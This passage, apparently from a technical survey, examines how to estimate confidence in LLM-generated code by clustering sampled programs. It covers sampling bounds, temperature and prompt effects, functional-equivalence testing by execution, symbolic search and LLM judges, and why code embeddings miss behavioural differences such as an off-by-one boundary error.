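$$\Pr[\hat C_n \ge t] \le e^{-n D(t\|C)}, \qquad D(t\|C) = t\ln\frac{t}{C} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-C}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how hard it is to mistake one probability for the other. Because $D$ is multiplied by $n$, doubling the number of samples squares the bound.

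Ravuri and Amarasinghe illustrate the bound with a gap of 0.2 between threshold and mass. They put $D$ at about 0.14, so that 100 samples limit the chance of a false acceptance to about one in a million. But $D$ depends on where the gap lies as well as on its size. For $t = 0.8$ and $C = 0.6$,

$$D = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} = 0.230 - 0.139 = 0.092$$

and the bound is $e^{-9.2}$, or about 1 in 10,000. The exact binomial probability is lower, about 1 in 60,000, but still some 16 times the published figure. With a gap of 0.2, $D$ reaches 0.14 only for thresholds above about 0.94 or below about 0.32. In their LiveCodeBench experiment, Ravuri and Amarasinghe saw no errors above a threshold of 0.57. For a class with a mass of 0.37, 100 samples and that threshold give a bound of about 1 in 3,700.

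These odds are still good, but they depend on having 100 samples. With ten samples, the bound for $t = 0.8$ and $C = 0.6$ is 0.40 and the exact probability is 0.17, so a class that the model produces 60% of the time will pass a threshold of 0.8 about one time in six.

The bound also covers only one class named in advance, but the algorithm accepts any class that reaches the threshold. With two classes of mass 0.5 and ten samples, a given class reaches a share of 0.8 about 5% of the time, and one or the other does so about 11% of the time. "False acceptance" here means accepting a class whose mass is below the threshold, whether or not the program in it is correct.

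### Finding the model's most common answer

An easier task than measuring the mass is to establish that the largest cluster really is the model's most common class. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote among $K$ independent samples returns the most common of $m$ possible answers with probability at least

$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the leader's margin over the runner-up. With two answers and a margin of 0.2, this guarantees 95% reliability at 150 samples. The bound is cautious, and a direct calculation gives about 65. Either number is far more than the ten samples typical of the research on semantic entropy.

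Better statistics can reduce the number of samples needed, but there is a limit. According to *BARS* (2026), any rule that certifies a majority needs a number of samples that grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. In its tests on mathematics problems, 16 samples per question were too few to certify a majority, and only a mode without the formal guarantee was practical.

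Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, had more success where the model's answers were concentrated. With Qwen3-30B, their test certified the most common answer to emergency-room questions at least 98% of the time, after about 12 samples on average. In a simulation meant to resemble a typical language model, it succeeded only 54% of the time within 256 samples. The user must also name the answer beforehand. Certifying whichever answer leads requires a further correction, and *CITE* leaves open whether the test would stay as fast.

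Their guarantee holds no matter how the user decides when to stop sampling. The plain share has no such guarantee. It is always 1.0 after one sample, so anyone who stops once it exceeds 0.8 will stop after the first sample.

### Other ways to summarise the clusters

Entropy is not the only statistic that can differ between sets of samples with the same largest-cluster share. The table compares several for ten samples that split 6–4 and ten that split 6–1–1–1–1:

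| Statistic | 6–4 | 6–1–1–1–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-cluster share | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropy, in nats (natural logarithms) | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Number of clusters | 2 | 5 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Fraction of pairs that agree | 0.47 | 0.33 |

*Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced the pairwise comparison to account for close rivals. For each rival cluster, it divides the size of the leading cluster by the combined size of the two, then multiplies these ratios together. It still gives the 6–4 split the higher confidence, because four small penalties together lower the score more than a single large one.

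The second set is more uncertain by every measure except the share, but it gives better evidence that its leading class is the most probable one. Two equally likely classes produce a split of 6–4 or wider about three times in four, so the first set is hardly any evidence that its leader is ahead. In the second set, the leader has six samples and each rival has only one. Entropy and cluster count describe how widely the model's answers scatter, while the share concerns the one program that the user will receive.

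The number of clusters is also harder to estimate, because ten samples miss rare classes. Wang, Song and colleagues found that calibration on grade-school mathematics problems stopped improving at about eight samples when they used cluster size, but needed more samples when they used the cluster count. That result is an average over 1,319 questions for one model, Mixtral-8×7B-Inst. On a single question, the share from eight samples can still have a standard deviation of 0.18.

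McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecologists, who use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey has missed. If $n$ samples form $k$ clusters, and $f_1$ of those clusters have a single member, the estimated total number of clusters is $kn/(n - f_1)$. For the 6–1–1–1–1 split, this gives 5 × 10/6, or about eight clusters, three more than appear in the sample.

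Missing classes also make entropy too low. McCabe and colleagues measured the error of the usual ten-sample estimate against a reference value from 100 samples that also used the model's token probabilities. On biomedical questions, their correction cut the mean squared error by more than half for all five models they tested. Small samples therefore bias the share upwards and the entropy downwards, both of which make the model look more certain than it is.

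Mean pairwise similarity doesn't require clustering. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) builds confidence scores from the similarities between all pairs of samples. If similarity were 1 for equivalent programs and 0 for all others, the mean would be the fraction of pairs that agree. That fraction is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two new samples match, because it doesn't involve selecting the largest cluster. Embedding similarities are rarely limited to 0 and 1. With a similarity of 0.98 inside clusters and 0.90 between them, the mean is 0.937 for the 6–4 split, 0.927 for the 6–1–1–1–1 split and 0.98 for complete agreement. These means can still rank requests, but they aren't probabilities.

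### Temperature

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured how much the share depends on temperature. They drew ten samples from an 8-billion-parameter model on each of 296 forecasting questions at ten temperatures between 0.2 and 2.0. The average share of the largest cluster fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose, while accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. The same model could therefore appear overconfident or underconfident at the same accuracy, depending on the temperature the user chose.

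No temperature suits every purpose. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that majority votes with many samples were often most accurate near a temperature of 1.0, while votes with few samples did better at lower temperatures. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so it takes more samples to identify the most probable answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), by contrast, argues that a consistent model should keep agreeing with itself at high temperatures. However, raising the temperature does not always reveal uncertainty. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, reports that a higher temperature makes little difference to calibration once a model has put nearly all its probability on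 a few outputs.

Some systems sample at several temperatures, as *SIMBA UQ* does to get more varied samples. The largest cluster's share then estimates its average probability mass over the temperatures used.

### Prompt wording

The share also applies to only one wording of the request. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked a model about 1,500 facts, each phrased two ways, and drew 16 samples per phrasing. The confidence from agreement between samples differed by 0.163 on average between the two phrasings. Matta et al. attribute this to drawing separate samples for each phrasing. Chance probably explains much of the difference but not all of it. For a class fixed in advance, the shares in two independent sets of 16 samples differ by 0.14 on average when the class has a probability of 0.5, and by less at any other probability.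 The remainder suggests that wording changes the distribution itself.

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes spreading the samples over paraphrases, for example by drawing one sample from each of six wordings instead of six from one. It reports that this separates right from wrong answers better on trivia questions, without a loss of accuracy. The share then estimates the average mass over wordings, which is arguably closer to what the hospital analyst wants. But the paraphrases must keep the meaning. If one of them changes "last year" to "the past twelve months", the queries will disagree because the questions are different.

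### Duplicate and dependent samples

Identical outputs from separate draws should all count, because each draw is evidence. If six of ten samples are the same text and the other four behave differently from it and from one another, the largest cluster's share is 0.6. Removing duplicates first would leave five programs and reduce the share to 0.2.

Copies that do not come from separate draws are a different matter. If a cache returns each of five outputs twice, the analyst has ten texts but only five samples. Milder forms of dependence have a similar effect. If every pair of samples has correlation $\rho$, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that $n$ of them are worth only

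$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten samples are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3, and no number of samples is worth more than $1/\rho$.

This analysis treats separate calls with the same fixed prompt as independent. Samples are dependent when they share something that was itself drawn at random, such as the opening of the model's reasoning. Suppose the model takes "last year" as the calendar year half the time and as the past twelve months otherwise. If software generates one plan and then writes ten queries from it, all ten may agree. The largest cluster's share is then 1.0, which is correct for queries from that plan, but the cluster's probability over fresh plans is only 0.5. More queries from the same plan would not reveal the other reading.

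### Frequencies and beliefs

Even a perfect estimate of the mass measures only how often the model gives an answer. Matta and colleagues distinguish this frequency from the model's belief, the probability it would assign to the answer being correct if it had coherent beliefs at all. As more samples are drawn, the fraction that match approaches the output frequency without further assumptions. It approaches the belief only if the belief equals the output frequency at the chosen temperature, an assumption made in most research on self-consistency.

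One test of whether the shares behave like coherent beliefs used questions that take two steps to answer. Giving the model the answer to the first step makes the task easier, so confidence should not fall, but it fell on 31% of questions. Some of these drops must come from sampling noise, since two estimates of the same probability mass from 16 samples each will often differ. Whatever their cause, they will affect anyone who compares shares between requests.

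*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that taking more samples makes a vote more likely to return the model's most common answer. On problems where that answer is wrong, more samples therefore make the vote more likely to be wrong.

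## Functional equivalence and the ways to test it

The share of the largest cluster depends on the rule that decides which programs behave alike. The exact standard is functional equivalence. By the definition of Ravuri and Amarasinghe, programs $A$ and $B$ are equivalent if

$$A(x) = B(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where $A(x)$ is the output of $A$ on $x$. Two equivalent programs may use different algorithms, and one may be far slower than the other, as long as their outputs always match.

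Applying the definition requires deciding which inputs are valid and what counts as output. Given an empty list, one function for finding the largest number may crash while another returns zero, but this doesn't matter if the task guarantees at least one number. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, compare programs only on valid inputs, and count errors and changes to the input as part of the outcome. By their standard, a function that returns a sorted copy of a list differs from one that also sorts the original. *EquiBench* (2025), a test of how well language models recognise equivalent programs, requires some of its C programs to have the same program state at all corresponding points of their execution, not just matching outputs.

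The input to a database query is the content of the database, so two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every database the schema allows. The hospital analyst's report concerns one database, so the queries need to agree only on that one. Queries that differ only on data the hospital does not have would give the same count.

### Why no general procedure can decide equivalence

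In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Given any program $P$ and input $w$, suppose program A returns 0 immediately, and program B runs $P$ on $w$ and then returns 0. A and B are equivalent exactly when $P$ stops on $w$, so a general test for equivalence would also decide whether any program stops. Bouchard and colleagues cite a broader result, Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

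Ravuri and Amarasinghe attribute the undecidability of functional equivalence to programs that may never halt. But equivalence is undecidable even for programs that always halt, if their inputs can be arbitrarily large. Given a program $P$ and an input $w$, let A always return 0, and let B take a number $k$, run $P$ on $w$ for $k$ steps, and return 1 if $P$ has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. A and B always halt, but they are equivalent only if $P$ never stops on $w$.

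If two programs always halt and have a limited set of possible inputs, running both on every input shows whether they are equivalent, but there may be far too many inputs to try. A program with thirty yes-or-no settings has over a billion possible inputs. Checking equivalence is coNP-hard, so a fast method that worked in all cases would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

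A single input can prove that two programs differ, but proving them equivalent requires ruling out a difference on every input. Methods that search for differences therefore tend to put programs that differ in the same cluster when the search is too short.

### Clustering by execution signatures

The functional clustering algorithm of Ravuri and Amarasinghe searches for differences by running the programs:

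1. Ask a model for $n$ programs.
2. Ask a model for $m$ test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox to get its execution signature.
4. Put programs with identical signatures in the same cluster.
5. If the largest cluster holds at least a share $t$ of the programs, return any program from it. Otherwise abstain.

Asking the model only for test inputs avoids one source of error, because a model that has misunderstood the task would probably also write wrong expected outputs. The inputs only need to show where the programs disagree.

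If the inputs are valid and the programs deterministic, equivalent programs always have identical signatures, so the only possible error is to merge programs that aren't equivalent. Adding an input can split a cluster but never join two. For a given set of samples, the largest cluster's share is therefore never lower than it would be under exact equivalence. Embedding clusters don't guarantee this, because they can separate equivalent programs as well as merge different ones.

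The size of the error depends on the inputs. Suppose two programs differ on a share $d$ of all inputs. One random input misses the difference with probability $1-d$, so $m$ independent inputs all miss it with probability

$$(1-d)^m$$

| Share of inputs affected | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

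If two programs differ on a fraction $d$ of inputs, it takes about $3/d$ random tests to get the chance of missing the difference below 5%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that hundreds of random tests are enough because most real defects affect a sizeable part of the input space, but boundary errors can be much rarer. Suppose one program counts readmissions fewer than 30 days after discharge, and another uses `<=` and so also counts those on day 30. If test inputs are random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the programs differ on one input in a thousand, and 100 tests miss the difference about 90% of the time, although a single test at 30 would find it.

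The formula also does not describe how Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose their inputs. They asked GPT-4o for a comprehensive list that included edge cases, which may catch boundary errors far more often than random inputs would. But a model's tests may omit the same cases that its programs mishandle. In the thesis version of the work, *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri (2025) suggests adding adaptive or adversarial input generators to expose such cases.

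By default, half the inputs in *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) are standard boundary values for each data type, such as 0, −1 and an empty list. A model writes the other half as typical examples. The standard values would not include 30, which is a boundary only in this task.

Sampling more programs does not make up for weak test inputs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe describe the number of samples and the number of tests as safeguards that compound. But suppose the model writes the `<` version 40% of the time and the `<=` version 30% of the time, and no test uses the boundary value 30. The two versions then form one cluster, whose share approaches 0.7 as the number of samples grows, instead of two clusters with shares near 0.4 and 0.3.

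### What functional clustering achieved

On LiveCodeBench, Ravuri and Amarasinghe report that errors among returned answers fell from about 65% to 2%, and to zero at a stricter threshold:

| Threshold on the share | Stated error limit | Tasks answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 2% | 36.8% |
| 0.45 | 1% | 25.5% |
| 0.57 | 0% | 15.6% |

The 65% is the error rate of an average sample. Returning a program from the largest cluster on every task lowers it to 49%. The rest of the improvement comes from abstaining on most tasks.

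The stated error limits seem to be shares of all tasks, not of the answers returned. At 0.45, the threshold labelled 1%, the method answered 54 of 212 tasks (25.5%). At least one of those answers must be wrong, because otherwise 0.45 would also have been a zero-error threshold, and one error in 54 is 1.9%. If the limits refer to all tasks, the 2% limit allows four errors, which would be about 5% of the 78 answers returned at that threshold.

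The zero error rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 33 answers. A method with a true error rate of 9% would get 33 answers right in a row about one time in twenty. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the thresholds on the same tasks they used to report the results, which makes the results look better than they would on new tasks.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe present the threshold as universal, but Ravuri lists much higher thresholds of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.84 for the short problems of HumanEval. The threshold of 0.57 let through no errors on LiveCodeBench, but its error rate on HumanEval would therefore have exceeded the 2% limit. The HumanEval results also come from GPT-4o alone, so the two experiments used different samples. Four wrong HumanEval programs still passed the threshold of 0.70, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe traced all four to misread prompts.

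### Several correct outputs, crashes and timeouts

Ravuri and Amarasinghe assume that every input has exactly one correct output, but many tasks allow several. For example, a program may return any shortest route between two towns, or rows in any order. Two correct programs can then return different outputs and land in different clusters, which lowers the confidence even though both are right. Ravuri and Amarasinghe removed seven such tasks from the original 219. With those tasks included, the method answered 31.1% of tasks at the 2% limit, compared with 36.8% without them.

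One remedy is to compare properties of the outputs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, by He, Sharma and David, does this on BigCodeBench, whose tasks often have a range of valid outputs. It groups programs by which conditions from the specification they satisfy. For the route problem, the conditions might be that the roads connect and that the length is minimal. Someone has to derive these conditions from the specification first, and the clustering can't separate programs that satisfy the same ones.

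Equivalence testing also needs a rule for programs that crash. If matching error types count as matching behaviour, ten programs that all fail with the same error on every input form one cluster with a share of 1.0. That share correctly measures their agreement, even though none of the programs is useful.

Timeouts are harder to interpret because they reveal no output. Ren and colleagues allow five seconds per run and never count two timeouts as a match. In one of their examples, the task is to count the $n$-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The model's programs checked every $n$-digit number, which is correct but takes too long when $n$ is large. The programs all used the same correct logic, but the method reported high uncertainty because they timed out. Ren and colleagues defend this as a cautious choice, since a program that does not finish in time may be of little use. However,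 it means the score partly measures speed, which is irrelevant to functional equivalence.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution analyzes the code to look for a distinguishing input. It replaces a concrete input number with a symbol $x$ and follows each possible path through the program, recording the conditions that lead down that path and the output in terms of $x$. A solver, which finds values that meet a set of conditions, then searches for an input on which two programs give different outputs.

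For example, the first readmission rule returns 1 if $x < 30$ and 0 if $x \ge 30$, while the second returns 1 if $x \le 30$ and 0 if $x > 30$. Pairing the first rule's second path with the second rule's first path gives the conditions $x \ge 30$ and $x \le 30$, with outputs of 0 and 1. The solver immediately finds $x = 30$, which random tests would probably miss.

A program can have too many paths to search them all. A loop that makes one yes-or-no decision per item has about a million paths for a list of 20 items. In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David therefore limit how deep the search goes. They describe each path by a trace, which holds the path's conditions and symbolic expressions for all its variables. Two programs match if their traces agree wherever the conditions are the same.

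Ravuri and Amarasinghe object that this separates equivalent programs. Unrolling a loop or replacing iteration with recursion changes the states a program passes through, even if its outputs stay the same. The traces would therefore differ, and the correct answer's probability would be spread over several clusters.

The objection fits the written definition, which requires all variables to match and not just the outputs, but it fits the experiments less well. Sharma and David used CrossHair, a Python tool that searches for an input on which two programs behave differently, and put each pair in the same cluster if it found no such input within ten seconds. Unrolling a loop doesn't change a program's behavior, so CrossHair wouldn't separate two programs that differ only in that way. It is more likely to wrongly group programs that do behave differently, when the difference takes more than ten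 seconds to find.

Their clustering rule can spread such mistakes. It treats equivalence as transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three share a cluster. This is valid for true equivalence, but here a "match" may only mean that the search ran out of time. CrossHair might find an input that separates A from C but fail to separate either from B. The rule would then put A and C in the same cluster even though CrossHair has shown that they differ.

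Cho and colleagues also use CrossHair and treat an unsuccessful search as a match, but they handle invalid inputs more carefully. If the problem states limits on the inputs, they pass these limits to the solver as assumptions. Without them, the solver may spend time on invalid inputs, or may separate two programs only because they treat an invalid input differently.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the greatest product obtainable from a group of numbers in a list of 1 to 13 integers between −9 and 9. All ten sampled programs passed the examples in the problem statement, but on the list [0, 0, −1] one program returned 0, which is correct, and another returned 1. The system found this input and put the two programs in separate clusters. It ended with four clusters, and the largest contained seven programs, all correct.

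Their system discards programs that fail the examples before it forms clusters, which changes the meaning of a cluster's share. If four of ten programs fail and five of the other six agree, the largest cluster has 5/6 of the remaining programs but half of all samples. The first figure estimates the probability of that behaviour among programs that pass the examples. It may well be more useful, but a threshold chosen for one figure will not suit the other.

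### Language models as equivalence judges

An equivalence judge needs neither test inputs nor a working environment, so it suits the same situations as embeddings. Bouchard and colleagues use Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, as the judge.

To save calls, the judge compares each new program only with one representative of each existing cluster. The model's original answer starts the first cluster and represents it. If a later program matches a representative, it joins that cluster. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster and becomes its representative. With one original answer and ten samples, this takes 10 comparisons if all the programs match and 55 if they all differ.

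The judge's answers are not always consistent, so the order of the samples can affect the clusters. When Bouchard and colleagues reshuffled the samples ten times, the AUROC typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04. This variation is small for an average over a whole benchmark, but the clusters for a single request may change more.

They also checked the judge's clusters by running the programs. They call a cluster pure if all its members gave the same results, and they counted only clusters with at least two members:

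| Language | Model that wrote the programs | Pure clusters | False splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| Python | GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 17.9% |
| SQL | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.7% | up to 45.1% |
| SQL | GPT-4o-mini | 93.1% | up to 42.4% |

The purity figures suggest that false merges are rare, but the evidence is stronger for Python than for SQL. For Python, the check compared outputs on 444 problems, leaving out cases with runtime errors. Including those cases lowered purity to 94.7% and 93.5%. For SQL, the check recorded only whether each query passed or failed, so two wrong queries with different results counted as agreeing. GPT-4o-mini solved only 21% of the SQL problems, so many of its clusters may be pure because every query in them failed.

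Bouchard and colleagues measured false splits in Python by grouping programs with identical test outputs and finding the largest judge-made cluster within each group. The false-split rate is the share of programs outside their group's largest cluster. For SQL, they treated all correct queries for a request as one group. The rates are approximate upper bounds because programs that agree on a few tests may differ on other inputs, and separating those programs would be correct.

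Bouchard and colleagues consider false splits the safer mistake because these make the model look less certain than it is, and they point out that their scores still ranked correct answers well. False splits are a bigger problem for someone who reads the share as a probability. If 45% of ten equivalent queries fell outside the main cluster, the share would drop from 1.0 to about 0.55.

False splits can also change which answer the system returns. Suppose six of ten queries are correct and the other four share the same mistake. If the judge splits the correct queries into two groups of three, the four wrong ones become the largest cluster. The largest cluster's share falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which indicates more doubt, but the system now returns a wrong query. This is more likely when the correct answer can be written in many ways and the mistake in only one.

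The error rates may differ for other judges. Bouchard and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the judge with the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, but noticeably worse results in some settings with GPT-4o-mini. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) tested models on programs altered by up to seven successive transformations and found that even simple changes can mislead them. Samples from a single model may be easier to compare than these altered programs, so a judge's accuracy on one kind of pair does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

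### Measuring how much programs differ

Exact signatures treat two programs that disagree on one input in ten the same as two that disagree on all ten. He, Sharma and David call this a poor abstraction for code and replace it with a distance. For clusters $i$ and $j$ and $N$ test inputs, the distance is

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ measures the disagreement on input $k$. It is 0 if both programs return the same value and 1 if they return different values or only one crashes. If both crash, it is 0.8 for different types of error and 0.6 for the same type.

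Their main score compares the cluster that contains the model's top-ranked program, $c^*$, with all the others, weighting each by its share $p_i$:

$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq c^*} p_i\, d_{c^*i}$$

Leaving crashes aside, the score is the average fraction of inputs on which a sampled program disagrees with the top-ranked one, which the user receives. Suppose ten programs split into clusters of seven and three, and the top-ranked program is in the larger cluster. If the clusters disagree on every input, the score is 0.3, or one minus the larger cluster's share. If they disagree on one input in ten, the score is 0.03.

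The rule for crashes produces an odd jump in distance. Two programs that fail with the same error on all ten inputs have identical signatures, so they share a cluster and their distance is zero. If they return different values on one input and fail identically on the other nine, their distance is (9 × 0.6 + 1)/10, or 0.64. Shared errors therefore add to the distance only when the programs differ on another input. He and colleagues found that fitting the penalties to each model changed the AUROC by about 0.01 at most, so the problem may seldom matter on LiveCodeBench.

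Ren and colleagues do not form clusters at all. For each pair of programs, they compute the fraction of test inputs on which the two behave identically, and here matching error types count as full agreement. With $N$ programs, these fractions form an $N \times N$ matrix $W$. They divide it by $N$, find its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and compute

$$H = -\sum_k \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

This is the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics. If each pair of programs agrees on every input or on none, the non-zero eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the programs, and $H$ is the ordinary entropy of those shares. A 7–3 split gives an entropy of 0.61. If the two groups instead agree on nine inputs in ten, the eigenvalues change from 0.7 and 0.3 to about 0.96 and 0.04, and the entropy falls to 0.17. Ren and colleagues divide by $\ln N$ so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

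Grading makes the scores less sensitive to a single strange input, which would split a cluster under exact matching. He and colleagues report that their scores predicted correctness better than several methods that do not grade disagreement. But a program that fails on one valid input is still wrong, and a graded score can hide this. Suppose five of the analyst's ten queries use `<` and five use `<=`, and only one of the ten test databases has a patient who returned on day 30. The largest cluster's share is 0.5, which shows the model is evenly divided between two answers. The graded score is 0.05, which looks like near-complete agreement, although at least half of the queries must be wrong.

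## What embedding similarity misses about program behaviour

Execution, symbolic search and equivalence judges are all used to detect differences in what programs do, but developers train code embedding models to find code that serves a given purpose. For example, when a programmer types "sort customers by last purchase", a search tool returns the functions whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

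### What code embedding models learn

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *CodeXEmbed*, describe the training of a model family that includes SFR-Embedding-Code-400M, which other researchers have used to cluster sampled programs. They turn many tasks into matching pairs, such as a description and a program, or a program and its translation into another language. Training then pulls the two members of each pair together and pushes everything else away, an approach called contrastive learning. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for code search, gives the usual formula. For a request $q_i$ and its matching code $c_i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the model is penalised by

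$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q_i, c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(q_i, c_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant, 0.05 in *CLARC*. The penalty is close to zero when the matching code is much more similar to the request than the other $N-1$ programs are. Those other programs were written for other requests.

In a batch of 1,024 pairs, the size Liu and colleagues used, if the matching code has a similarity of 0.80 to the request and all the others have 0.30, the penalty is only 0.05, so the model has little left to learn from this request. If one of the others is replaced with a copy of the matching code in which `<` has become `<=`, and that copy has a similarity of 0.799, the penalty rises to 0.71 and training would start to push the two versions' embeddings apart. But an ordinary batch would contain such a copy only by chance.

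*OASIS* (2025) makes the training task harder by pairing code with descriptions of other functions from the same repository, which are closer in topic than random ones. This teaches a model to tell related functions apart, but those functions still have different purposes. One of the training tasks in *CodeXEmbed* works against separating right from wrong code, because it rewards the model for placing a faulty program and its error message near the corrected program.

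Research in this area can also use "functionality" very loosely. In *COCLUBERT*, Hägglund, Peña and colleagues aimed to cluster machine-learning code by functionality, and treated two functions as similar if their names shared words such as "train" or "save".

Embedding similarity suits a search engine, which has to find one relevant function among thousands of irrelevant ones. But samples for a single prompt nearly all have the same purpose, and the correct ones often differ from the incorrect ones in a detail that the embedding model was trained very little to detect.

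### Ten programs for one request

Suppose the hospital analyst asks for a Python function that takes a list of days between discharge and readmission, and counts the values below 30. The model writes ten programs. Three are correct loops and three are correct recursive versions, in which the function calls itself on the rest of the list:

```python
def count(days):
    total = 0
    for d in days:
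        if d < 30:
            total += 1
    return total

def count(days):
    if not days:
        return 0
    return (days[0] < 30) + count(days[1:])
```

The other four are loops with `d <= 30`, which also count patients who came back on day 30.

Running all ten programs on a list that contains a 30 separates them into two clusters, one with the six correct programs and one with the four faulty ones. The largest cluster's share is 0.6, and the user gets a correct program.

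For the embeddings, assume a similarity of 0.99 between programs of the same kind, 0.985 between a correct loop and a faulty one, and 0.90 between any loop and any recursive version. Average linkage then gives these results:

| Comparison | Clusters | Largest-cluster share | Program returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 6 correct; 4 faulty | 0.6 | Correct |
| Similarity threshold 0.988 | 4 faulty loops; 3 correct loops; 3 recursive | 0.4 | Faulty |
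| Similarity threshold 0.95 | 7 loops, 4 of them faulty; 3 recursive | 0.7 | Faulty |
| Similarity threshold 0.85 | All 10 | 1.0 | Faulty |

At 0.95, the embeddings group the programs by structure. The method gives higher confidence than execution does, and places it in a cluster where four of seven programs are wrong. It also returns one of the wrong programs, because each faulty loop has three near-duplicates in the cluster, one more than each correct loop has, and this pulls the centre slightly towards the faulty loops. Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score gives the same grouping, which scores 0.88 compared with 0.50 for three clusters.

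A false merge alone can raise the largest cluster's share but not lower it, and a false split alone can lower it but not raise it. At 0.95 both mistakes happen. The correct class loses its three recursive programs, and its three loops merge with four faulty programs, so the largest cluster grows from six programs to seven.

The two mistakes can also cancel out. If only two of the correct loops were clustered with the four faulty ones, that cluster would hold six programs and its share would be 0.6, the same figure that execution gives, but assigned to a wrong program. A test of an embedding method against execution therefore needs to compare which programs are clustered together as well as the shares.

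Some false merges leave the returned program unchanged. If nine correct loops and one faulty loop form a single cluster, its centre lies among the correct ones, so the user still gets a correct program, but with a stated confidence of 1.0 where 0.9 would be accurate.

### Rewrites that leave behaviour unchanged

The similarities in this example are invented. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, measured how far real embeddings move when a program's text changes but its behaviour does not. They tested 14 embedding models, four built for code and ten for general text, on 100 short programs in each of C++, Java and Python. GPT-5.4 rewrote each program in five ways:

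- **Data and declarations:** changing how the program writes constants, declares variables or stores values.
- **Control flow:** rewriting loops, branches and conditions, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.
- **Functions:** moving code into or out of helper functions.
- **Inert code:** adding branches that never run or helpers that nothing calls.
- **Format and names:** changing layout, comments and the names of local variables.

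Each kind of rewrite came in three strengths, depending on whether it altered up to a third of the program's blocks of code, up to two thirds, or more. Sun and colleagues kept a rewrite only if it passed 100 tests and a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, confirmed that it had made the requested change without altering what the program does. They also inspected a fifth of the rewrites by hand. This left 4,500 pairs of an original and a rewrite. For each pair they computed

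$$\text{shift} = 100 \times (1 - \cos(e, e'))$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the two embeddings. A shift of 5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95. The table gives average shifts under the strongest rewrites for five of the models:

| Model | Data | Control flow | Functions | Inert code | Format and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-Code-3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
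| Jina-Code-1.5B | 10.1 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 |
| TE3-Large | 11.4 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 13.8 |
| UniXcoder | 24.3 | 16.7 | 37.1 | 45.3 | 28.8 |

Control-flow rewrites caused the smallest shift in all 14 models at every strength. Among the strongest rewrites, inert code caused the largest shift in 13 models, but in the three Qwen3 models, changes to format and names caused a larger shift than changes to functions. Among the lightest rewrites, format and names caused the largest shift in eight of the 14 models. These results are less uniform than Sun and colleagues suggest when they describe inert code and function changes as consistently the most disruptive.

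Abdaljalil and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.95 for trivia answers. At that threshold, the average shift from the strongest inert-code rewrites would separate a rewritten program from its original in all 14 models, and the average shift from the strongest control-flow rewrites would do so in six.

Sampled programs contain unused variables and redundant checks, though rarely code added to confuse a reader. One sample may also use three helper functions where another uses none. Removing unused code before embedding would prevent some false splits, but differences in the use of helper functions are harder to remove automatically.

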